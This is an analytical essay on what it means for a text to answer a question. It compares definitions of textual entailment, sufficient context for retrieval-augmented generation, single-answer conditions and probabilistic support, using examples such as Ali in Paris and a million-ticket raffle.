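The words "would infer" exclude some hypotheses that a text clearly supports. For example, the text "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" supports the hypothesis that Charles does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing. Typical readers would not infer this, because most have never heard of ablutophobia and the idea would not occur to them. But changing "would infer" to "can infer" would allow bad inferences, since a confused reader who is told that Tom is from Paris can infer that he is from Italy.

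Korman and colleagues settle on "would be justified in inferring". Roughly, someone is justified in an inference if it is reasonable for her to make it given what she knows about the two statements and her other background knowledge. She can be justified in an inference she never makes, so the definition handles the case of Charles and his bath. They also drop "most probably true", because it would imply that a text saying someone entered a large raffle entails that she lost. In their final definition, T textually entails H if a person reading T would typically be justified in inferring the content of H from the content of T. They note that whether T entails H can vary with the group of readers, such as chemists or New Zealanders.

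Korman and colleagues' definition separates inferring something from believing it. If a text states that the moon is made of green cheese, a reader is justified in inferring that it is made of cheese, but not in believing it. A false text can therefore still answer a question. Rashkin and colleagues get the same result with "according to".

### When good steps do not add up

Korman and colleagues argue that a justification can exist without a given person having it. If all the news channels have reported that Smith was found guilty, there is a justification for believing it, but someone who hasn't watched the news doesn't have that justification. This is their reply to the objection that the word "justified" brings back the problem of the difficult theorem. A proof justifies the theorem, but a person who sees only the axioms doesn't have the proof, and so isn't justified in inferring the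 theorem.

From this they conclude that textual entailment is not *transitive*. "Taller than" is a transitive relation because if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol. In a 100-step proof where each line follows trivially from the one before it, a reader of any line would be justified in inferring the next, so each line textually entails the next. If textual entailment were transitive, the axioms at the start would textually entail the theorem at the end, but a reader of the axioms would not be justified in inferring the theorem.

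Their practical example is a user searching for whether every non-prime integer greater than 1 is a unique product of primes. A page that lists only the standard axioms of set theory would disappoint the user, even though a "yes" follows logically from those axioms.

This argument holds even if every step is certain. When the steps are only plausible, a chain can also fail because small doubts accumulate. If each of seven steps has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the earlier ones, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

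Both points matter for systems that answer a question by breaking it into parts. A judge that approves each inference separately must also assess the whole chain of inferences to show that the text answers the question. An AI model might be able to prove the theorem from the axioms and correctly tell the user "yes", but the user would be relying on the model's proof. If the model printed the proof, that would be a different text, which could answer her question.

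The definition doesn't specify how much work a reader may do to reach a conclusion. Seeing that Charles isn't afraid of baths takes one short step, and Korman and colleagues count it even though nobody would normally take it. They don't count a conclusion that takes 100 steps. Most questions that people put to documents fall between these cases. Working out Harrison's age takes a subtraction and a check on his birthday, which almost anyone can do. A question about a tax form might take ten such operations, and an adult might be justified in believing the result only after doing the sums on paper.

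### What readers infer and what they may infer

This view has a descriptive version and a normative one. Dagan's wording is descriptive: an inference counts if readers do in fact make it, and we can find that out by asking them. Korman's wording is normative, so an inference counts if readers would be right to make it, which a survey can't settle.

Researchers often treat whether an inference is justified and whether ordinary people would accept it as the same question. MacCartney's (2009) thesis, *Natural Language Inference*, defines the task as determining whether a hypothesis "can justifiably be inferred" from a premise, but also calls an inference valid because an ordinary person would probably accept it. In his example, the premise is that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow more than expected, and the hypothesis is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases.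 He points out that the airlines might not have disclosed their costs. Still, most people would accept the inference, and it is reasonable because the pollsters presumably learned about the costs by asking. Both standards therefore give the same result in a case like this.

It matters whether a mistake is common. One text in the first PASCAL contest dates the first settlements at Jakarta to "perhaps as early as the 5th century AD". The contest accepted the hypothesis that they were established as early as the 5th century, with no "perhaps". In another text, the government *claims* that two out of three Americans are fat, and the contest accepted that two out of three are. Dagan and colleagues list both pairs among those where the inference is plausible but not certain. They may well be right about what people typically infer. But the first writer expressed a doubt and the second attributed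 the figure to the government, and a model that repeated the contest's answers would drop both qualifications.

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis found further slips in the third contest, including six in which annotators treated something past as if it still held. One text reports the collapse of a Dutch coalition government made up of three parties, and the hypothesis is that three parties form a Dutch coalition government. Careless reading may not explain all of these. Annotators in the first contest had instructions to ignore tense, because a text and a hypothesis might come from different dates, and the same rule may have applied in the third.

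The descriptive version also has trouble when there is no typical response. In the first contest, a second annotator judged every pair and disagreed with the first on about 20 per cent. The organisers discarded those pairs and then removed another 13 per cent that looked controversial. So for about a third of the original pairs, they had no label they would defend as what a typical reader would infer.

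Korman and colleagues argue for the normative version from inferences that readers overlook, such as the one about ablutophobia, but common mistakes are a better reason to prefer "justified". As they mention in a footnote, one could instead show the reader both the text and the hypothesis, and ask whether she would infer the hypothesis from the text. Annotators already work this way, and a person who saw the hypothesis about Charles would surely accept it. However, a reader who overlooks the word "perhaps" may still overlook it after seeing the hypothesis.

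Which version is better depends on the purpose. An editor checking whether a headline will mislead people needs the descriptive one, because she needs to predict their mistakes. Someone deciding whether an AI model should answer a question from a document needs the normative one, since the model should not repeat a mistaken conclusion just because many people would draw it.

But the normative version requires a standard of justification that annotators can apply, and "reasonable given what the reader knows" gives them little guidance. Even specialists apply such a standard differently. In the study by Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, three experts judged whether the inference in each pair was open to doubt, and they were unanimous in only 48 per cent of cases. They disagreed, for example, about whether making Marlboro implies owning the brand.

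Another of their pairs shows how hard the judgement can be. Carl Smith fell into a coma after a skating accident, and on August 8 his parents consented to turning off his life support machine. The hypothesis is that he died on August 8. Many readers would infer this, and the contest accepted it. But the inference looks much weaker once the experts' notes spell out its two missing premises: that turning off such a machine always results in death, and that the hospital turned it off on the day the parents consented. The first is too strong, because some patients go on breathing without the machine. The second is a guess about how quickly hospitals act.

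Writing down the missing premises may be the most workable way to apply the normative version. An annotator can't easily say whether a reader "would be justified", but she can often say what the reader would have to assume and whether that assumption is true. But Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis estimate that this takes an expert several minutes for each pair. At five minutes each, a dataset of 570,000 pairs would take more than 47,000 hours.

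## The view that the text must settle one definite answer

A test of entailment needs a candidate answer to check. Someone who types a question into a search tool doesn't have one, so the tool must use the question and the passages it finds to decide whether to answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition for this situation in *Sufficient Context*. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model along with the user's question. Researchers had often judged such passages by their relevance, but a passage can be about the right subject and still not contain the answer.

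*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the same researchers, gives an example. The question is which famous laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage about the usual causes of 404 errors is relevant but insufficient, while one that traces the code to Room 404 at CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is sufficient. The story seems to be a myth, but a text can be sufficient even if it is false. The reader still has to supply the fact that CERN is a laboratory, which isn't in the passage.

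### Two wordings of the definition

In the formal version, a text is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is "plausible" given the question and the information in the text. "Plausible" here means that the answer is of the right kind, whether or not it is correct. If the question asks for a person's birthplace, for instance, the answer should be a location. In the tag on the Paulsons question, "plausible" meant "likely".

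Joren and colleagues also define sufficiency more loosely, calling a text sufficient if it has all the information necessary for a "definitive answer" and insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Rashtchian and Juan use only this looser wording.

The formal definition and the gloss are not equivalent. Suppose the question is where Bob was born, and the text says only that his mother was born in New York. New York is the right kind of answer, and the text doesn't rule it out. If "given the information in the text" meant only "consistent with the text", almost any text would be sufficient for almost any question. Only that phrase sets the standard of support, and the formal definition doesn't explain it. Joren and colleagues don't count the text about Bob's mother as sufficient, so the gloss is a better guide to what they mean.

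Joren and colleagues built their definition on the "according to the source" test of Rashkin and colleagues, which checks whether a given answer is right according to the text. Joren and colleagues ask only whether such an answer exists, so their test doesn't need a reference answer. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of questions about Mexican regulations, instead starts from a reference answer and checks whether the text supports every fact on which that answer depends. This makes the verdict easier to verify, but someone has to write the answer first, and a text that clearly supports a different answer will fail.

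Joren and colleagues say that a text may be insufficient if the question requires specialised knowledge that the text does not supply. This suggests that a reader may use ordinary knowledge, such as what CERN is, but the paper doesn't define the line between ordinary and specialised knowledge.

### Bob, Mia and Ali

In Joren and colleagues' example, the text about Bob becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, because a reader can then deduce the answer from those two facts. They expect a model to combine facts in up to four such steps, or "hops", but not to infer connections missing from the text.

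The limit of four gives at least a rough figure for how much work a reader may do, which Korman and colleagues left open. Under this limit, a text can determine an answer and still be insufficient. One question in the analysis asks how many cyclists have won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year. The text lists the events and the winners, so a patient reader could match them year by year. The automatic rater called the text insufficient, which the analysis attributes to "too many hops".

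The ban on inferring connections can be strict too. Another question is who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text says that this is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons. The rater again said "insufficient", because the text doesn't state that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Most people would infer that from the title without noticing.

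In Mia's case, the question is what sport she plays, and the text mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count the text as sufficient because it has the answer whichever Mia the user means. This stretches the idea of one definitive answer. The best reply would be conditional: basketball if the user means the Mia from New York, volleyball if they mean the one from California.

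In the last case, the question is what country Ali lives in, and the text says that he lives in Paris. Joren and colleagues call the text insufficient because he might live in Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. They call it sufficient if it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

Ali's first text also allows a conditional answer, yet it is insufficient and Mia's is sufficient. The best explanation seems to be that the user can resolve the doubt in Mia's case but not in Ali's. She presumably knows which Mia she is asking about, so she can pick out her answer, but she doesn't know which Paris the writer meant. Joren and colleagues instead present Ali's case as an ambiguous question and Mia's as an ambiguous text, although the unclear word is in Ali's text and in Mia's question. They require the text to resolve any ambiguity in the question, and by that rule Mia's text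 would be insufficient.

The rater may have treated a similar question that way. It rejected a text for the question "Who is the spouse of a cast member from King of the Mountain?" because there were many cast members and nothing indicated which one the user meant.

### What the train journey adds

Joren and colleagues say that after the train journey it is "almost certain" that Ali lives in France, since nobody can take a train from Texas to France. To get from the text to that answer, a reader has to add several things:

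- Marseille is the city in the south of France.
- No railway crosses the Atlantic.
- The only places called Paris worth considering are the ones in France and Texas.
- The Paris where Ali boarded the train is the Paris where he lives.

The first three are facts about geography, or close to it, and most readers would grant them. The last is a guess. A man from Paris, Texas, on holiday in France could take the train to Marseille, and the writer could say so in the next sentence without contradicting anything. We can infer from the railway only that Ali's journey began in France. The answer is therefore defeasible, though the word "definitive" might suggest that the definition accepts only deductions.

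High probability alone would not be enough for Korman and colleagues, as their raffle example showed, and a Texan tourist on the train to Marseille is surely more likely than a win in a million-ticket raffle.

### The same step, accepted and refused

Korman and colleagues accept the inference from Paris to France in their sentence about Algerians, but Joren and colleagues reject it when Ali lives in Paris. Both groups nevertheless allow geographical knowledge. Joren and colleagues needed it to use the train journey and to know about Paris, Texas.

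The two groups differ in what they assume about the name. Korman and colleagues say in a footnote that they imagine the sentence in a setting where "Paris" naturally refers to the European city. They decide what the sentence means before asking what follows from it. Joren and colleagues make no such assumption, so the text itself has to exclude the other Paris. If Ali's text came from a French newspaper, or if the sentence about Algerians came from a newspaper in Lamar County, Texas, the two groups might well agree.

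For a sentence with no known source, the refusal looks too strict. Paris in France has roughly eighty times the population of Paris in Texas, and people who mean the Texan one usually say so. An unqualified "Paris" seems about as likely to mean the French city as a passenger from Paris to Marseille is to live in France. If "almost certain" is enough when the text mentions the train journey, it is arguably enough when the text doesn't mention it.

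However, a search system often cuts passages out of their documents, so a passage from a Texan local paper may reach the model without the paper's name. The model then can't rely on the setting that Korman and colleagues take for granted. Refusing to guess would prevent some mistakes in such cases, though the system could also prevent them by keeping the source's name with the passage.

*RAGalyst* (2025), a system for evaluating retrieval-augmented generation, uses a still stricter rule. Its prompt forbids the judge from making assumptions or using prior knowledge or common sense. Taken literally, this rule makes Ali's text insufficient even after the train journey, and the passage about CERN insufficient too.

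### Exactly one supported answer

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly require a single answer in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They wanted to train reasoning models to abstain when a question lacks necessary information. They write F(c, q) for the set of answers that a context c supports for a question q, and they call the question answerable only if this set has exactly one member (|F(c, q)| = 1).

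In one of their mathematics problems, Anna has a budget of $16 and has already spent $4. She buys two books at the same price and has $2 left. The question of what each book costs is answerable because only one price fits, (16 − 4 − 2) / 2 = 5 dollars.

Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices herself. How many slices are left? If the pizza has n slices, the remainder is n − n/3 − n/4 − 2, or 5n/12 − 2. That makes 3 slices if n is 12 and 8 if n is 24. The problem doesn't give n, so it doesn't support one answer over the others.

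The condition comes from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which defines "supported" more precisely. The set contains the answers that the premises logically entail. A problem has a missing premise if the full list of premises entails exactly one answer and the list without that premise does not. By this definition, Jenny's set is empty, because the premises entail neither 3 nor 8. In standard logic, contradictory premises entail every answer, so the set has many members and the question is unanswerable. Requiring exactly one answer therefore removes one of the faults that Korman and colleagues found in strict implication.

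Even in mathematics, the condition relies on a convention about what readers may add. Suppose Jenny hands out only whole slices. Then n must be a multiple of 12, and since hardly anyone cuts a pizza into 24 slices, 3 is a good guess. We reject it because readers learn in school to solve word problems using arithmetic and the stated numbers, not guesses about how people cut pizzas. The same convention lets us ignore sales tax on Anna's books.

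Fan and colleagues removed a numerical condition from each of a set of school problems. Deletion alone did not guarantee that a problem became unanswerable, so they had people check the results and discard any that were still solvable in some way.

Ordinary prose has no such shared convention, so we can't count the supported answers until someone has decided which background knowledge and which steps to admit. If "Paris" means the French city by default, Ali's set is {France}. If the reader has to consider Texas, no single country is left, so learning that there is a Paris in Texas makes an answerable question unanswerable. For the Paulsons, the set is {yes} under a lenient rule and empty under a strict one. The single-answer condition adds to the choices about knowledge and strength but can't replace either.

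The condition also requires a rule for when two answers are the same. The source on George Harrison gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943, which entails that he was born in 1943, in February 1943, and on the 25th of that month. All three are correct answers to "When was George Harrison born?", but nobody would call the question unanswerable because it has several correct answers. The rule must either count them as one answer or keep only the most specific.

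Questions with several good answers are harder to accommodate. Rashtchian and Juan mention a Wikipedia table of the nine food allergens that US labels must declare. "How many are there?" has one answer, but "Name one of them" has nine, so a literal reading of the condition makes the second question unanswerable even though the table lists every answer. The question about Mia also fails the condition, because the text gives two sports and doesn't settle which Mia the user means. Here the 2026 condition contradicts the ruling by Joren and colleagues. It seems best to apply the condition only to questions that ask for a single answer, and to give conditional answers in cases like Mia's.

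### A language model as the judge

Because their definition doesn't need a reference answer, Joren and colleagues could ask a language model to apply it. They took 115 questions with texts from four standard datasets, and people labelled each text as sufficient or insufficient. To make the task hard, they included texts closely related to the question that still did not answer it. They then compared several automatic methods with the human labels:

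| Method | Uses the reference answer? | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions and one worked example | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller model built for rating | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions only | No | 87.0% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% |
| Searching the text for the reference answer | Yes | 80.9% |

The best method was right on 107 of the 115 items and the entailment model on 95. With so few items, the best method's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87 to 96 per cent. It is also unclear how much of the gap reflects better reading, because the entailment model had to check one particular answer, and a text can be sufficient because it supports a different one, for example when two people share a name. The published error rates imply that 17 of the entailment model's 20 mistakes were rejections of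 sufficient texts, which is what we would expect if it was checking for one answer rather than judging sufficiency.

Searching the text for the reference answer gave the right result on 93 items, only two fewer than the entailment model. So at most 22 items tested anything subtler than whether the answer appears in the text.

FLAMe processes a long text in pieces of 1,600 tokens (roughly 1,200 words), and the method counts the whole text as sufficient if any one piece is. It would miss the answer about Ali if his home and his train journey fell in different pieces. It would also miss a contradiction between two pieces, although contradictory information makes a text insufficient under the definition.

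Gemini's instructions omit the definition and the remarks about Bob, Mia and Ali. Gemini has to work through any assumptions and arithmetic first, then judge whether the text is "sufficient to infer the answer to the question". In the worked example, the question is when the publisher of a railway safety booklet by Roald Dahl ceased to exist. According to the text, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated from 1963 to 2001, and the example gives 2001 as the answer. An organisation can stop operating before it is dissolved, so the example teaches the model to accept a merely plausible step. Adding the example raised agreement with the human labels by seven items.

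A score of 93 per cent shows that the model can reproduce these people's judgements on items like these. Researchers can therefore use it to label thousands of texts and compare datasets or search methods by one fairly stable standard. But the score doesn't show that the standard is right, because a model could agree just as well with people who followed Korman and colleagues and assumed from the start that Ali lives in France. The finding that models often answer correctly from texts the rater has rejected doesn't show that the standard is right either, since a more lenient rater would have rejected fewer of them.

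The rater also agrees less well with labels that other people made for other purposes. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) used the same method with a different model, GPT-4o, on 11 sets of questions, and accuracy ranged from 59 to 88 per cent. Some of this variation must be due to the change of model and to harder questions, but some of the labels are also open to dispute. One question is how much Metallica earned from their 2004 tour. The text says that their 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour, and the dataset's label is "sufficient". In one run, a model rejected this figure because it was the band's total income for the year, but in another run it accepted it. The rejection seems right, since the total presumably includes record sales, so the text doesn't settle how much the tour alone brought in.

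Jain and Garimella built their own method, which asks a model what information is missing and then checks whether it really is missing. The check accepts reasonable inferences as evidence. Their method beat the earlier rater on nine of the 11 sets but did much worse on the other two, scoring 58 per cent on one of them against the earlier rater's 78. They treat strictness as a setting the user can adjust, which fits these mixed results better than the idea that one rater is more accurate.

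Raters given the same instructions can still disagree. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) asked two language models whether each of 4,290 sets of documents supported the core of a reference answer fully, partly or not at all. The two models gave the same label in 70 per cent of cases. As a check, Kochergin and Konovalov paired 858 questions with documents retrieved for other conversations. One model accepted none of these pairs and the other accepted 4 per cent, but a smaller model accepted 31 per cent.

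Such a check identifies a rater that accepts almost anything, but it can't show which definition a careful rater follows. One could test that by giving the rater Ali's text with and without the train journey. A rater that follows Korman and colleagues should accept both versions, one that follows Joren and colleagues should accept only the version with the train, and one that follows the *RAGalyst* prompt should reject both.

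## The view that sufficiency is a matter of degree

The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" supports the answer "France" fairly well, and the train journey to Marseille strengthens that support. A judge who can only call a text sufficient or insufficient has to choose how much support is enough, and two judges who agree on the strength of the support may still choose different thresholds. Some researchers would therefore have the judge report how strong the support is and let whoever uses the answer decide whether it is enough.

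### Support as a rise in probability

Glickman and Dagan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment*, expressed this idea in terms of probability. A text t *probabilistically entails* a hypothesis h if h is more likely to be true given the text than it was before:

P(h | t) > P(h)

For example, "John was born in France" doesn't guarantee that John speaks French, but makes it much more likely. If a text passes the test, P(h | t) is the degree of confidence in h.

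Comparing the probability with the earlier one has much the same effect as NIST's condition on background knowledge, because an unrelated text doesn't change the probability.

Glickman and Dagan base the probability on the fact that someone wrote the text, not only on the text being true. Most people whose fathers were born in Italy were born there too. But writers who mention that a man's father was born in Italy are usually describing someone born elsewhere, so Glickman and Dagan deny that the text entails that the man was born in Italy. The text might still make it more likely that he was born there than it is for a random person. The example therefore seems to show that P(h | t), the probability that he was born in Italy given the text, is low, not that the text fails to raise it.

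A rise in probability alone is a weak requirement, since "John owns a suitcase" slightly raises the probability that John is in France today. Glickman and Dagan add that most applications would also need P(h | t) to be high. Glickman, Dagan and Koppel (2005), in *A Probabilistic Classification Approach for Lexical Textual Entailment*, told two judges to accept a statement only if they could infer it from a news paragraph with high confidence. Their program accepted a statement whenever its estimated probability rose at all, and it matched the judges about 70 per cent of the time. They found this cut-off almost optimal, but the program's estimates came from crude word counts, so the result doesn't show that any real rise in probability is enough.

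The definition also doesn't specify which knowledge a reader may use, because P(h | t) depends on what the person estimating it already knows. Someone who doesn't know when Flag Day is would put the probability that the Paulsons married on it at roughly one in 365.

### Ratings in place of labels

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) collected such probabilities in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*. They asked crowd workers how likely each hypothesis was given its premise, using 61,597 pairs from Bowman and colleagues' image-caption collection that each already had one of the three NLI labels.

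Each worker saw five pairs at a time, each with its own slider, and adjusted the five scores relative to one another. The slider had 10,000 steps, and a logistic curve converted its position into a probability, which made the steps much finer near 0 and 100 per cent than in the middle. Chen and colleagues chose this scale because people are more sensitive to the difference between 0 and 1 per cent than to that between 50 and 51. Two workers rated each pair, a third also rated it if their sliders were more than 2,000 steps apart, and the final score is the average. To qualify, workers had to estimate some known probabilities, such as the chance that a tossed coin comes up heads.

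All five hypotheses for the premise "A man is singing into a microphone" have the label "neutral", but the workers gave "A man performs a song" 95 per cent and "A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium" 0.6 per cent. Some ratings reverse the order of the labels. For a premise about a boy who hits a ball with a bat, "The kid is playing in a baseball game" has the label "entailment", but its rating is 78 per cent, lower than that of the neutral "A man performs a song".

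The ratings also contain information that the labels lack. Chen and colleagues trained one model on roughly 500,000 pairs, replacing each pair's label with the average rating for that label (93 per cent for entailment, 42 for neutral and 2 for contradiction). They trained a second on only about 55,000 pairs, but with individual ratings, and its predictions correlated better with people's ratings (0.63 against 0.50).

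A single rating is still imprecise. When Chen and colleagues collected new ratings for the same pairs, the new averages correlated with the old ones at 0.70. An average also doesn't distinguish doubt from disagreement, since 50 per cent may come from two workers who are both unsure or from two who are sure of opposite answers. Some ratings are mistaken. For example, workers gave 92 per cent to the hypothesis that a woman making a design on a loom is a seamstress, though a loom is for weaving and a seamstress sews.

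### From a rating to a decision

The main practical argument for ratings is that people with different needs can use the same ones. Suppose a right answer gains b, a wrong answer costs c and abstaining scores zero. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average. This is at least zero when

p ≥ c / (b + c)

If a mistake loses four times what a right answer gains, the threshold is 4/5, or 80 per cent. If it loses nine times the gain, the threshold is 90 per cent. The table applies both thresholds to the man with the microphone, with b set to 1. Where the rating is below 50 per cent, "no" is the more likely answer.

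| Question | Rating | Likelier answer | Average gain if a mistake costs 4 | Average gain if a mistake costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is he performing a song? | 95% | Yes | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Is he performing on stage? | 84% | Yes | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Is he singing a special and meaningful song? | 15% | No | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Is he performing in a bar? | 14% | No | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Is he singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium? | 0.6% | No | 0.97 | 0.94 |

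The first two hypotheses pass the 80 per cent threshold, but only the first passes at 90. If "no" also counts as an answer, a system should answer all five questions at the 80 per cent threshold and two of them at 90. A photo search tool might use the lower threshold and a newspaper's caption writer the higher one, without anyone relabelling the data. With the label "neutral", both would have to abstain on all five. The Stanford group's labels "likely" and "unlikely" gave users some choice of threshold, but only at the boundaries between labels.

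Recent proposals for scoring language models use the same rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and a right answer earns one. The penalty is 4 points at a threshold of 80 per cent and 9 points at 90 per cent. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a right answer 1 − t and a wrong one −t, which gives the same ratio.

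The calculation is only as accurate as the probability it uses. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note that language models tend to give coarse estimates and to favour common numbers. If a model gave 90 per cent to both of the first two hypotheses in the table, the higher threshold could not separate them.

The threshold may also have little effect on whether a model abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent at a threshold of 75 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer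 was right.

This suggests applying the threshold outside the model, to a probability checked against real results. Moon tried this too, and the share of questions answered then could not rise as the threshold rose. But a correction worked out on one set of questions did not transfer reliably to another. A user who sets a threshold of 90 per cent therefore needs evidence that the ratings are accurate for questions like hers.

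### The million-ticket raffle

Even a perfectly accurate probability may not show whether a text answers a question. Korman and colleagues give the text "John entered a million-ticket raffle" and the hypothesis "John lost the raffle". If John has one ticket and one ticket wins, the probability that he lost is 99.9999 per cent. By the calculation above, a system should say that he lost even if the penalty for a mistake is 900,000 times the reward for a right answer.

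Yet the text leaves open who won. Korman and colleagues accept that a reader would be justified in inferring that John *probably* lost. They deny that she would be justified in inferring that he lost, because someone wins the raffle and she has no good reason to think it isn't John.

If the text settled that John lost, a list of all million entrants would settle that each of them lost, and the reader would have to conclude that nobody won. Raising the threshold to anything below 100 per cent doesn't help, because a large enough raffle would still pass it. A threshold of 100 per cent would exclude every raffle, but it would also exclude Ali's train journey and most of what people learn from newspapers.

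Suppose a newspaper names Mary as the winner, and it prints a random entrant's name by mistake once in every 10,000 raffles. The probability that Mary won is about 99.99 per cent. This is lower than the probability that John lost given only that he entered, but the newspaper plainly answers the question of who won. If the newspaper's answer meets a given probability threshold, "John lost" does too. Probability alone therefore cannot define sufficiency.

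### Separating support from the base rate

Defenders of degrees can reply that we should separate the support a text gives from the *base rate*, which is how common the outcome is anyway. Suppose a reader knows the size of the raffle and thinks there is one chance in 100 that John entered. Learning that he entered raises the probability that he lost from about 1 per cent to 99.9999 per cent, and the probability that he won from one in 100 million to one in a million. Both rise a hundredfold, so the text supports losing no more than it supports winning, and losing is far more probable only because most tickets lose.

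This also exposes a fault in Glickman and Dagan's definition. Since both probabilities rise, the text probabilistically entails both that John lost and that he won. Also requiring a high probability removes "won" but keeps "lost", the answer Korman and colleagues reject. To exclude "lost", we have to compare how well the text supports each competing answer.

The reply is less convincing when the text supplies the odds. Suppose the reader knew that John had entered a raffle but thought it had only ten tickets. Learning that there were a million raises her probability that he lost from 90 to 99.9999 per cent. This time the text favours "lost" over "won" by a large factor, but it still contains no information about the result of the draw.

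A better test may be whether the text would probably have been different if the answer had been different. If John had won that same raffle, the newspaper would probably have printed his name instead of Mary's. The sentence about his entry could have stayed exactly as it was. (If anything, a local newspaper is more likely to mention an entrant who won, for the same reason that a report about an Italian father suggests a son born elsewhere.)

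Ali's first text does reasonably well on this test. The size of the French city provides only a base rate, but a writer who meant the Texan city would probably have written something different. Ali's case is therefore better than the raffle, even though the raffle gives a much higher probability.

The problem also arises outside raffles, as the man with the microphone shows. With the lower penalty, the calculation favoured the answer that he isn't performing in a bar, which had a probability of 86 per cent. The premise gives no reason for that answer. It makes a bar more likely than it would be for a man we know nothing about, and "no" is the better guess only because there are so many other places to sing. "Yes, he is on stage" may have a similar weakness, since the caption could read the same if he were in a recording studio.

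We could estimate how much of a rating comes from the base rate by having other people rate each hypothesis without its premise. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with a model, and its predictions from the hypotheses alone correlated with the ratings at about 0.41. They attribute this to a hidden bias in how people wrote the hypotheses. Some of the correlation may also reflect base rates, because performing a song is more common than singing the national anthem at a stadium, whatever the premise is.

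But rejecting every answer that relies on a base rate would be too strict for many uses. If John asks whether to plan his retirement around the raffle, he needs the odds. A system can give him those without implying that the text answers the question, by saying that he almost certainly lost but that the text doesn't report the draw.

### What recent scores measure

Researchers have recently proposed several scores for how well a text answers a question, and they don't all measure the same thing. Suppose the question is which nine allergens US food labels must declare, and a passage lists six of them. The passage is two-thirds complete, but the probability that its six allergens are the whole answer is zero. A reader who knows that there are nine can be fully confident of both judgements. Completeness, probability and confidence can therefore differ widely for the same text and question.

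Decker, Amblard and Breitholtz (2026), in *Do we need to answer that question?*, mainly measure completeness. They had a language model write 7,124 questions that might arise at particular points in 60 recorded British conversations. Two annotators scored each question 0 if the rest of the conversation did not answer it, 1 for a partial answer and 2 for a full answer.

A score of 1 can't go into the threshold calculation, because it doesn't mean that an answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Annotators gave a 1 for partial answers, but also when the speakers said that they didn't know. Decker and colleagues averaged the two annotators' scores, so a final score of 1 can mean two judgements of "partly" or one "not at all" and one "fully". Annotators agreed most on questions that the conversation did not answer, and the line between a partial and a full answer was often unclear.

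Partial completeness may also be useless to the person asking. Each of the two facts about Bob's mother is half of the evidence, but neither alone shows where he was born.

In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) therefore combine a scale of evidence with a yes-or-no decision about whether to answer. For each question they prepare four texts, which contain no real support, partial support, just enough support, and enough support with extra material. They train a model to abstain on the first two and answer from the other two. In testing, it abstained on 93 per cent of the insufficient texts, and for 81 per cent of the questions it first favoured answering at the text with just enough support. This approach suits questions that need a fixed set of facts, but it doesn't help with the Ali example, where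 the doubt is about how far to trust an inference from a single fact.

Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, proposes a single "answerability" score for systems that search documents:

confidence × coverage × (1 − ambiguity) × (1 − conflict)

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. "Confidence" is how closely the best passage matches the question, and "coverage" is the share of the question's words that appear in the passages. "Ambiguity" is the average of several warning signs, such as a very short question or an unclear pronoun. "Conflict" is how much the passages differ.

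Despite these names, the score seems to measure how well the search went, not probability, completeness or anyone's confidence in an answer. The sentence "Nobody knows what country Ali lives in" contains every important word of the question "What country does Ali live in?" but doesn't answer it. The train journey to Marseille strengthens the case for France without adding any of the question's words. Conflict is also hard to detect from similarity, because "The trial began on December 16" and "The trial did not begin on December 16" are very similar sentences. The reader needs both facts about Bob's mother, but the passages that give them might be quite dissimilar.

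The product of the factors is also hard to interpret. Four factors of 0.8 give 0.41, which would be the chance of meeting four independent conditions if the factors were probabilities, but they aren't. Baidya acknowledges that the working system applies separate cut-offs to the factors instead of multiplying them, and adds a language model's judgement. This system chose correctly between answering, asking the user for more information and abstaining in 38 per cent of 900 test cases, compared with about 33 per cent for random guessing.

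Baidya also makes a good objection to relying on any single score, because a low score could describe cases that call for different replies. Suppose someone asks whether she is entitled to redundancy pay, and the text says that employees qualify after two years of service. The system could ask how long she has worked there, or answer that she qualifies if she has worked there for two years. But if the documents don't mention redundancy pay at all, asking her won't help.

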